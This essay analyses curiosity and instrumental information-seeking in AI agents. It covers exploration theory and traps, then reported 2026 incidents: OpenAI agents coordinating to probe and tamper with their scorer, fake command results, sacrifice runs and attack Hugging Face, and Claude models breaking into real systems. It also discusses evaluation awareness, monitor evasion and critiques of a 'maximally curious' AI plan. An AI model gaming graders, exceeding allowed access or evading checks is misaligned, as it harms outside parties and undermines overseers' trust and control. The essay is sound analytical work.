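If the new action starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent will never find out, and from then on it will get half the reward it could have had. An asymptotically optimal agent can't accept even a small chance of such a loss. Cohen and colleagues think their theorem makes it seem reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the likely gain isn't worth the risk.

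But an agent that weighs risks this way may still take large ones. Suppose the first attempt also has a probability d of destroying the agent, leaving it with no reward. The attempt is then worth (1 − d) × 0.5875, which is more than 0.5 if d is below about 15%. An instrumental explorer would therefore accept a 14% chance of its own destruction here for a modest expected gain. Its estimate of the danger could also be badly wrong, and in the Heaven or Hell problem it would have to guess.

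### Why KL-KSA avoids traps

Orseau and colleagues found that KL-KSA avoids inescapable traps, even though it seeks only knowledge. This makes sense because the agent adds up the information it expects to gain over its whole lifetime, and a trap would reduce that total.

Suppose a house has ten safe rooms, each containing 1 bit of information, and a cellar containing 2 bits. The cellar has a 30% chance of locking the agent in permanently. If the agent visits the cellar first, it can expect 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 9 bits. If it visits the cellar last, it gets all 12. Survival is therefore an instrumental goal for an agent whose final goal is knowledge. In a world where there is always much more to learn, the agent may never have good reason to enter the cellar. In this small house, it would enter after exploring the other rooms, because being trapped would no longer stop it from learning anything.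 KL-KSA also relies on its hypotheses about where traps are, so it could still fall into one that it considered very unlikely.

This is consistent with the theorem, even though BayesExp and Inq explore in much the same way as KL-KSA, because BayesExp's bursts of exploration and Inq's expeditions have a limited length. An agent on a one-step expedition would go straight to the cellar, because 2 bits is more than 1, and ignore everything it could have learned afterwards. Aslanides and colleagues describe BayesExp as an agent that usually pursues reward but explores whenever the expected information gain is above a threshold. This threshold falls towards zero, so the agent goes on investigating smaller and smaller uncertainties.

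Thompson sampling is a clearer example because it places no value on information. It presses the red button whenever it samples a hypothesis under which pressing is the best action.

| Agent | Does it value information? | Does it have to keep testing everything? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | As a means to reward | No |
| KL-KSA | For its own sake | No |
| BayesExp and Inq | For its own sake during bursts of exploration | Yes |
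| Thompson sampling | No | Yes |

The danger in the theorem therefore comes from the guarantee of asymptotic optimality, rather than from valuing information. An agent without curiosity would still face that danger if it had to meet the guarantee, and an agent can value knowledge above everything else without having to keep trying every action forever.

It is harder to say what should replace the guarantee. In an online discussion of the theorem in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader said that even weak optimality seemed too strong and asked for a weaker guarantee that would still be useful. The only suggestion in reply was a guarantee that the agent will do at least as well as a mentor who explores on its behalf. Designers who require good results on average over the worlds they consider likely soon end up back at maximising expected utility, as was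 also pointed out there, and that permits the 14% gamble.

### Experiments with fatal dangers

Cohen and colleagues tested three agents, BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, in a 10 × 10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step forever. Dispensers, at least five moves from the start, had a 75% chance of giving a reward of 1. The agents initially treated each square as equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. In 20 simulated runs, all three explored until they fell into traps. An agent that left its exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were received more reward than any of them.

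These agents' own beliefs gave them good reason to stay put. With those probabilities, the expected gain from a possible dispenser on an unknown square is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19 points per step, while the expected loss from a possible trap is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points per step. An agent that only compared these figures would not step onto an unknown square. These agents stepped onto unknown squares because their designers had added exploration to ensure optimality in the long run.

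*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested built-in drives more directly. Its grid contained walls, deadly lava, and ice on which the agent slipped at random. One agent earned a bonus for information gain and another for *empowerment*, a measure of how much the agent's choice of action determines what happens next. The agents could move forward, turn left or turn right. Empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, when each of these actions has a different and certain result, and 0 when the result doesn't depend on the action.

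The simplest agents ran for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds. The agent that sought information discovered the most, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to perfect its predictions and slid from there into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment never died because it stayed where it started, which makes sense if it had as much control over its next step there as on any other firm ground. An agent rewarded for the sum of information and empowerment explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it recognised that it couldn't control its movements there, and made more discoveries per death.

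Mantiuk and colleagues also trained agents for a million steps to learn their own model of the world from the screen. Combining the two drives gave these agents a smaller advantage. In other grids, where walls moved at random, the information-seeking agent fixated on the walls. Information gain shouldn't, in theory, reward an agent for watching noise, but the researchers found that it often failed to distinguish what the agent had yet to learn from what nobody could predict.

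This is consistent with the result about KL-KSA because the agents faced different situations. Lava ended only the current episode, so the agent could die many times in one round and keep learning, whereas KL-KSA avoids traps because they end its learning. The experiment shows that a curiosity bonus can make an agent careless about a danger that only forces it to restart. Engineers often train agents in these conditions.

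In their 2018 experiments on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues deliberately reduced the penalty for dying in a game. They counted the curiosity bonuses an agent could expect after "game over", because it could still find new things in its next game. They give the example of a player called Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If she fails, her real loss is the time it takes to replay the dull parts.

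Suppose the room is worth 10 points of curiosity to Alice, she has a 30% chance of reaching it, and playing safely is worth 4 points. If death ended the game for good, the attempt would be worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, so she should play safely. If she only loses 1 point and replays after dying, she can still get 4 − 1 = 3 points by playing safely after a failed attempt. The attempt is then worth 3 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 points, so she should try it.

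When agents played Montezuma's Revenge with only a curiosity bonus as reward, they found more rooms if the bonus continued past death than if it ended there. One training run reached 21 of the 24 rooms in the first level. This better exploration is presumably why a designer would let the bonus continue.

The agents that kept "dancing with skulls" also had a bonus of this kind, and Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in another game, *Pitfall!*. They tentatively suggested that the agents behaved this way because dangerous moments stayed rare in their experience. This fits a record of the bonus during one game, which spiked at four moments when the agent lost a life and at eight when it narrowly escaped an enemy.

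None of this harmed anything outside the game. But a policy trained this way could cause real damage if it controlled a robot, because it would have learned to take risks in a game it could always restart.

### Harm to the explorer and harm to others

A trap is a state that limits the agent's own options, whether or not it limits anyone else's. Suppose engineers model a delivery robot by recording only its position and battery level. Every state in this model is recoverable because the robot can always return to its earlier position and recharge, even if it runs over a cat on every trip.

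In the inequality V > c + w·h, the risk of a trap increases c, the agent's own loss, but doesn't change h, the harm to others, or w, the weight the agent's goals give that harm. An agent can therefore be very careful about traps and still have no reason to protect bystanders.

The theorem covers harm to others as well as the explorer's own death, because E can be any event. If E is the poisoning of a town's water supply, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent that keeps getting opportunities to poison the water will eventually do so, unless it loses those opportunities first, for example by being destroyed.

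Making an agent better at protecting itself can make it more dangerous to other people. Suppose each experiment has a 1% chance of poisoning the town and a 5% chance of destroying the agent, and never does both. The chance that the agent poisons the town before destroying itself is 1 in 6, or about 17%. If the designers remove only the risk to the agent, the chance that it poisons the town within 100 experiments is about 63%.

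KL-KSA could also avoid a trap by making someone else take the risk. In a larger house with plenty left to learn, it might never go into the cellar itself. But if it could send a person down and listen to what happened, it would gain information without risking its own future learning. Its formula has no term for harm to that person. An instrumental agent that ignored harm to others would make the same choice if what was in the cellar affected its task.

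Empowerment doesn't solve this problem either. It helped the agents in the lava world because the dangerous places were also places where they had little control. Around people, danger and lack of control don't always coincide. People move unexpectedly and get in the way, which makes the results of an agent's actions less certain, much as the ice did. An agent that valued control over its surroundings might therefore prefer to lock people out. Mantiuk and colleagues scored their agents partly by discoveries per death, which is a useful measure of how safely an agent explores an empty grid. But it counts only the agent's own deaths, so in an occupied building an agent could score very well while killing everyone else inside.

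## Probing systems and learning how one is tested

*Probing* means acting on a system to find out how it works or what it allows. Most probing is harmless, and some is unavoidable. A programmer who inherits a program without a manual has to try things and see what happens. An agent that tests which of its actions set off an alarm is also probing. It gains *situational knowledge*, which covers what it is, how its developers train and grade it, and whether anyone is testing or watching it.

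An agent can have situational knowledge without having looked for it. A language model reads about language models during training, a prompt may state that the task is a test, and a puzzle about finding a secret code in an invented company looks like a test to almost anyone. Probing means seeking such knowledge out, as a student would by searching the examiner's bins rather than just noticing that an exam repeats last year's questions. An agent could exploit the knowledge however it was acquired, but an agent that probes has also shown that it wants the knowledge, and it may do damage while getting it.

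### What it is worth to know the grader

As in the example with the three files, a fact about grading can be worth much more to an agent that pursues good grades than to a curious one. Learning whether a grader reads an agent's working or only its final answer provides at most 1 bit of information. If knowing this raises the agent's score by 0.1 points on each of 500 tasks, it is worth 50 points, while a curiosity bonus of 0.05 points per bit would add at most 0.05 points, and only once.

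An agent may also be unsure what determines its reward. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, imagine a reward-seeking agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, while an operator in Oxford judges its work and types in a number. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward could be whatever number someone enters at the operator's keyboard, or it could be how satisfied the operators are. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards while the agent works normally, because satisfied operators type high numbers. To tell them apart, the agent has to do something abnormal, such as taking over the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter argue that it would benefit from trying this, because it could then change its strategy to suit the result.

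Some invented numbers show how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.6 per step by working. Controlling the keyboard earns 1 per step if the keyboard hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, and after one failed step the agent can go back to work. If p is the probability that the keyboard hypothesis is true, making the attempt changes the agent's expected total by

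0.4 × 1,000 × p − 0.6 × (1 − p)

With p at 1%, the agent gains about 3.4 points from the attempt, which is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.15%. But the agent is already almost certain that the attempt will fail, so the result provides only 0.08 bits of information on average, for which the same curiosity bonus would add 0.004 points. An agent that wanted only to learn would therefore find many other things more interesting.

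If the operators would shut the agent down after a failed attempt, leaving it with no further reward, it should make the attempt only if p is above 60%. Below that, it has reason to look for a less noticeable experiment, such as changing one digit of one grade and seeing whether its reward changes.

Cohen and Hutter present the argument informally, as a reason to design pessimistic agents, and don't claim that it is conclusive. The argument also assumes an agent that wants reward itself, which training may or may not produce. But in July 2026, agents trying to pass a test went to great lengths to learn what would count as passing.

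### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI models exploit flaws in software. Each agent received a target program, a flaw to use, and instructions to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some discovered they could leave messages in a store of software packages that they all used.

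Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened next. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its highly persistent internal model, and most or all of the others were copies of a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

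Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of its tasks, the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The first message on the board was a request for help with a task of this kind.

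Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them calculate the flag for any task. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check the record of each agent's actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, because they expected the scorer to find the flag in that agent's record.

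As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents were wrong. OpenAI's scorer didn't read the records, and an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag it had calculated. If the agents had known this, they would have had no reason to do most of their later work, but they had no easy way to learn it. Submitting a flag as a test would have ended an agent's run before it could see the result.

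The agents started several large research projects. They tried to replace their targets with versions that the specified flaw could defeat, to alter the records of their own actions, and to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. At least 20% expressed a clear interest in altering their records, and at least 96 agents, about 7% of those studied, faked the result of a command. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that any wanted to fool people.

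The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. The agent that coordinated much of the research also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the machines that supplied the target programs, and it assigned other agents to look for a connection. They found none. The coordinating agent then seems to have lost interest in the attack, as an instrumental seeker should when information turns out to have no use.

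### Giving up a run for information

No agent could watch its own grading, so one that called itself 49903 proposed that agents set up a small program before submitting their answers. The program would detect the scorer at work and post what it observed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues call these programs trip-wires. A faulty trip-wire could interrupt the grading and make the agent fail its task. Even if the trip-wire worked perfectly, the agent that set it up learned nothing from it, because that agent had stopped running by then.

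When its turn came, 49903 had planned a more ambitious version that would have interfered with the scoring. It estimated that this would help in fewer than 5% of cases and carried a risk of perhaps more than 20%, so it removed the device minutes before submitting. Like the agent with the pump, it weighed the value of an experiment against its drawbacks, although 49903's numbers were guesses.

Other agents went ahead. The coordinator told some agents to recruit volunteers that had almost used up their budgets, and the recruiters sometimes pressed them hard. One volunteer's trip-wire eventually revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Another volunteer had a very large budget left and worried about forfeiting its chance of success, but it thought it was poisoned. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," and in the end it agreed.

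Agents made similar sacrifices in the project to replace the targets. To test whether a crashed target would restart as the easier version the agents had prepared, an agent had to try to crash its own target, and it would almost certainly fail its task if the plan didn't work. In a related experiment, one agent tried to force a restart of its container, the closed environment it ran in. It never reported back, and the others warned each other not to repeat the test.

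These sacrifices are hard to explain by an agent's interest in its own score or by its curiosity. The information from a trip-wire would arrive after the agent's last choice, and the agent would never see it, so it could neither help the agent pass nor satisfy its curiosity about how the scorer worked. The experiment makes sense for an agent that gives weight to other agents' success. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and its report would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By giving up its run, it loses 0.02 expected passes and gains 3 for the group.

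Sharing information does not use it up, so information is unusually valuable to agents that care about one another's success. In the inequality V > c + w·h, a fact worth only 0.01 to each of 700 agents has a value V of 7 for an agent that counts all of them equally. Such an agent would accept far more harm to outsiders to get that fact than it would if it were working alone, even if it gave harm the same weight.

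### Why the agents joined in

Wijk and colleagues used AI models to analyse the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The models tagged every reason they detected in an agent's reasoning, so one agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
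| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

For about 60% of the agents, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or records. OpenAI's report instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The accounts overlap, since the record of another agent's run could contain both a solution and a clue about the scoring. But Wijk and colleagues' account fits the circumstances better, because many agents were already very confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and they could calculate their flags without help from Hugging Face.

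Curiosity might explain some of this. On finding the message board, one agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and many others were also excited. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and hoped to find something interesting to share. The investigators paraphrased one agent as deciding to do some work for its intellectual value and because it might help a peer.

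That last remark is the best evidence of curiosity in the investigation, but it is weak. The excitement mostly followed discoveries that the agents could use, such as a source of help, a working password or a successful fake, so it may have come from the usefulness of the discoveries rather than from curiosity. Language models have also read many people's exclamations, so the words may reflect a style of writing more than a motive. The tag "opportunistic exploration" is no clearer, because it fits any agent that searches a folder for something useful, whether or not the agent is curious.

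Careful inquiry isn't a sign of curiosity either. When containers began restarting for no apparent reason, the agents first blamed memory errors, then dropped this idea after finding cases that didn't fit. One agent wrongly predicted the next wave of restarts from very little evidence. Another then built a monitor that logged restarts automatically and could help distinguish between several explanations. Although this resembles good science, the agents had a practical reason to study restarts, since they hoped that one might load an easier target.

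Training probably explains much of the agents' readiness to probe. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a local copy of a social media site and make it show a particular time, but the page it was using had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment widely, found that its browser had far more control over the machine than it should have had, and used that control to change the time, for which it received a positive reward. OpenAI also found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more frequent over part of one training run.

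OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the message board if they had harder tasks or did more reasoning. A model that has learned never to give up would be expected to behave this way. The finding is compatible with instrumental search, because reward for solving tasks by probing could produce either a habit of probing or a goal of solving tasks that makes probing useful. For 49903 and the coordinator, the evidence favours the goal. Other agents behaved more as if by habit. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in the attack, often quickly and with little thought about whether it would help with their own tasks.

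The wish to help peers may also come from training. OpenAI trains its models to work together through a collaboration tool, and found that the research model had occasionally improvised other channels in training and received reward for it. The count of 21 agents tagged as wanting to help their peers may understate the importance of this motive, because many others gave away discoveries without any clear benefit to their own tasks. Obedience may also have played a part, since one agent that gave up its run reasoned that it should obey the collective.

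The best explanation of the incident is therefore that agents that had learned to probe and to cooperate sought information about the scorer instrumentally. Curiosity may have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain the incident. The incident also doesn't show whether OpenAI had given these models a curiosity bonus. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the research model. OpenAI's analysis attributes the behaviour to rewards for completing tasks and doesn't mention a curiosity bonus.

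The evidence about motives has other weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so they had to leave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that these copies often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags in the table carefully, and they couldn't question the research model. Most records also lacked small parts of what the agent had done.

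An agent's written reasoning may also misdescribe its motives. But the agents often admitted in writing that they were going beyond their task, and some questioned whether this was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the email complied. These doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though. A search of all the records found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

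### Models that failed to check

In other incidents, AI models did harm partly because they learned too little about their situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model was told to retrieve a flag from an invented company's computers and that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access. Anthropic has studied three of the cases in depth.

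Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as the invented one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and attacked it in four runs. It almost never questioned this assumption or tried to test it. When Anthropic replayed parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A little more inquiry could have prevented harm in this case.

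Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. It then used a password leaked by one of those systems to enter a real security company's database. It maintained throughout that it was in a simulation, but never systematically tested this. Anthropic later showed each command's result in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the exercise, the model had clearly treated the result as a sign of the real internet for only about 1% of its actions.

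One explanation is that the model had no instrumental reason to find out whether the internet was real, because the answer did not affect whether the package could capture the flag. In five places the model reasoned that its next step would work in either case, although none of these steps was itself harmful. An agent whose only goal is to capture the flag has reason to study the scorer, but no reason to find out whether it is hurting someone.

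This explanation doesn't quite fit, because a plain enough statement of the truth could stop Mythos 5. When Anthropic replayed the exercise with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this more often but generally carried on. When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never continued with the original upload, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. By Good's theorem, an agent that would stop if it knew the truth has reason to look for the truth when looking has no downside.

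Momentum may explain why the model didn't stop. Anthropic inserted a reminder about which systems the exercise covered at various points in the replays. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped 90% of the time. When the model had taken three turns since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. A consistent expected-utility maximiser wouldn't respond so differently to the same reminder just because it had read it a few steps earlier. The model seems to have persisted with what it was already doing and interpreted new evidence accordingly.

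During an exercise, an unreleased Anthropic model reached the internet while looking for its target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether this internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. It judged 31% of the evidence to be signs of a real internet, while a separate copy judged 66% of the same evidence that way. When Anthropic replayed the investigation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

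This model's problem was biased inquiry, so a drive to investigate more would not necessarily have helped. A bonus for information gain might even have rewarded it for becoming confident in the wrong answer, since the measure depends on how far beliefs move, not on whether they move towards the truth. Removing the reason for the bias did help. Anthropic replayed the exercise from around the point when the target failed and told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model ended the task within four turns in every replay. When Anthropic gave it this option only after it had begun wondering whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns in 40% of replays.

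In the original run, the model eventually recognised a real company's name and ended its attack. This was partly luck, since in replays from that point it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic's investigation also shows why written reasoning is weak evidence of motive. The company first reported that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The same caution applies to the reasons the OpenAI agents gave for wanting to understand the scorer, although the trip-wires and the coordinator's change of course support what they wrote.

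Mythos 5 also answered differently when told that the operators wouldn't read its answer. When Anthropic paused the exercise to ask about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. The effect is modest, but it suggests that what a model believes about its audience can change what it admits. Anthropic's question supplied the information about the audience, so the model hadn't gone looking for it.

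### Recognising a test and looking for one

Developers have begun to measure how often their models reason about tests. One measure is *verbalized metagaming*, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, defines as reasoning in a model's written chain of thought about matters such as how someone will grade or reward it. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports more verbalized metagaming in that model than in GPT-5.5.

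The trend continued later in 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than September's GPT-6 Astra. He adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without saying so. If he is right, counting a model's written remarks about being tested will miss some cases where it recognizes a test, and a fall in the count could mean only that the model has stopped mentioning them.

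Good results are harder to interpret when a model may have recognised that it was being tested. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models given difficult or impossible tasks attack more than they are allowed to. Without the released product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. GPT-6 Astra may respect limits, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. OpenAI has since added a warning to GPT-6 Astra's system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

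None of these measurements shows a model seeking knowledge about its tests. A model can write pages about how its grader probably works without opening a file or trying a command to find out. Using such knowledge is also different from seeking it. Forkast reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw GPT-5.6 Sol anticipate how it might be monitored and take more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks. That is worrying, but a model could do this by guessing. The best evidence of seeking comes from the incidents in which the OpenAI agents experimented to learn about their scorer and Anthropic's unreleased model ran tests to learn whether its surroundings were real.

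An experimenter could directly measure why a model seeks information about its grader by giving it an optional way to get that information, such as a file that takes some effort to open. In half the runs, knowing what was in the file could raise the model's score. In the other half, the model would know that its score was already final. If the model opened the file only when doing so could raise its score, the search would be instrumental. If it opened the file just as often in both halves, the experimenter would have to test for curiosity or habit, perhaps by offering an equally novel file about something else.

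## What an AI would do if understanding were its final goal

The agents that attacked Hugging Face sought information mainly to pass a test. Elon Musk has proposed an AI that would seek understanding for its own sake. In July 2023, when his company xAI was new, he said the best safety plan he could think of was a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe. He argued that it would favour humanity because humanity is "just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI trained to be good could become the opposite.

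The blogger Scott Alexander quotes this case and argues against it in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk defended it at length to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. In October he still named truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important principles for making AI safe, according to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson.

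The argument needs five premises:

1. Developers can give an AI the final goal of understanding the universe, and the AI will keep that goal as it becomes more capable.
2. An AI with this goal will find people more interesting than anything it could replace them with.
3. It will stay interested in them.
4. Its best way to learn about people is to let actual people go on living.
5. An AI that keeps people alive in order to learn about them will treat them well.

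Alexander thinks the plan wouldn't work and would be bad if it did. The second objection is the easier place to start.

### Interest without care

Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their research usually harms the flies. A maximally curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happens. Its goal would give it no reason to avoid any of this, because it would care about pain only as something to learn about.

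Patel raised a similar problem, which is that people try to understand the universe but don't help chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. He returned to the comparison in October and suggested that a superintelligence would probably treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, by marking out a boundary and watching from a distance.

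But people protect chimpanzees largely because they care about animals and nature. Curiosity has also led scientists to keep chimpanzees in laboratories and infect them with diseases. The reserves are evidence of how curious creatures act when they also have other values.

### More interesting than what?

Musk told Patel that people are more interesting than rocks. Patel asked whether they are also more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free up material for only a tiny number of extra robots, all alike, and that the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objects that an AI that wanted variety could build different kinds of robots. He adds that a maximising AI will compare people with every possible alternative, and that rocks are a very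 weak one.

We can write the AI's choice as a comparison of three quantities. Let H be what it would still learn from people if it left them alone. Let S be the part of H that it could learn without them, from records, brain scans and simulations. Let G be what it could learn by putting their land, matter and energy to another use. The AI keeps people only if

H − S > G

Suppose H is 100, S is 95 and G is 10. People are ten times as interesting as the alternative, but the AI still does better to replace them, because it loses only 5 of the 100 and gains 10.

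Musk's answer to Patel implies that G is small. That is plausible for an AI with a whole galaxy to use. But people would occupy a large share of what an AI still confined to Earth could reach, so G would matter most early on, when the AI first had the power to choose.

H may fall over time. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, but once they knew the result they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. After a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might find sentient lizard-people more interesting. Musk's best reply is that humanity keeps changing. He argued in the October interview that a society spreading across several planets would offer far more to study than a dead universe. This could keep H high if people kept surprising an AI that had watched them for centuries, but it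 would also give the AI a reason to unsettle them whenever they became predictable.

S, meanwhile, rises as the AI becomes more capable. Alexander suggests that it might dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and then simulate people in contrived situations. The simulated people could be crude, like the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who are little more than sets of preferences about traffic. Nate Soares makes the same point more generally: keeping humans around is not the most effective or efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky conclude that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are an inefficient means of producing truths.

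Nobody knows how close S could come to H. A small error about one person could grow into a large error about a city, so a careful investigator would want to check the simulations against real people. But a few thousand people in a laboratory might be enough. Even if simulations stay poor, the argument gives an AI reason to preserve a sample of humanity but little reason to preserve the other eight billion people.

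### Learning about a town and being certain about it

Musk told Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go. thezvi replies that this question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

How an AI would pursue understanding depends on what its designers mean by the word. Suppose a town has eight equally likely futures, depending on facts about its people that the AI doesn't know, so the AI lacks 3 bits of information. If it wants to be as certain as possible as soon as possible, it can destroy the town and know the town's future at once. If it wants to gain as much information as possible, it does better to watch, which gives it 3 bits. Destroying the town would teach it nothing, because it already knows how that would end.

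A goal of gaining information therefore avoids thezvi's objection, but it gives the AI a reason to make the future less predictable. If poisoning the harvest would make 16 futures equally likely, the AI would gain 4 bits by watching which one happened, so it would poison the harvest.

### The curiosity that training produces

So far the AI has had the goal its developers intended, but Alexander doubts that they could give it that goal. He imagines that they reward every action that seems curious and punish every one that doesn't. The AI uncovers Mayan cities in the jungles of Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's icy moons, and passes every test of curiosity they give it.

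Several goals would produce this behaviour. The AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on the things people find interesting. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that by emptying the solar system, because it would then know everything about what was there. It might be curious only about things that exist, in which case it might forbid people to have children, because they would make the world more complicated. Or it might seek complexity, measured in a way that ranks random noise above people. Rewarding information gain instead of surprise removes the preference for noise. But Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would be best satisfied by something people would find very boring.

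Yudkowsky and Soares think events have already borne out this kind of worry. In 2025 xAI instructed its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk failed to fix the problem by changing the instructions and concluded that the fault was in the underlying model. He also complained that Grok was too eager to please.

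Yudkowsky and Soares take this to show that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, because instructions placed ahead of a user's message influence a model much less than training does, and we can infer little from a chatbot's outburst about what it would pursue if it were far more capable. Their other claim, that training an AI to seek truth doesn't make it care robustly about truth, doesn't depend on Grok.

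Even an AI that cared about knowing the truth might not tell it. Patel reminded Musk that physicists had discovered true things while working for the Soviet and Nazi governments. He also imagined an AI that designs a rocket engine too complicated for people to check, and earns its reward by falsely claiming that the design is what they wanted. Musk answered that "Reality is the best verifier", since a rocket with a mistake in it blows up. But as Patel said, an AI can lie to people while being right about physics. It may even learn more by lying, just as researchers learn more from a trial when they don't tell patients who is getting the placebo. Musk granted that nothing guarantees Grok will keep to its mission, and said xAI was working on tools for tracing a model's errors and attempts at deception to their source.

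Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people. Companies can also test whether today's models follow orders by giving them office work, whereas it isn't clear what use a maximally curious AI would be in an office. Alexander sees little evidence for Musk's fear that a moral AI could flip into its opposite. If such flips did happen, he adds, a curious AI could flip too, and come to prefer boring moon dust to interesting cities.

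### The burning house

Musk's original proposal relies on curiosity alone to make an AI safe. Steven Byrnes considers an AI that also cares about people, and he thinks a curiosity drive makes such an AI less safe. His burning-house example came from an exchange with a reader who had argued that curiosity might help. The reader wrote that an AI that has to save someone from a burning house should be curious enough to consider every available option.

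Byrnes replied that he was asking whether the AI would try, not whether it would succeed. An AI that cares about the man inside may still hesitate if it also wants to see how people behave when they are on fire.

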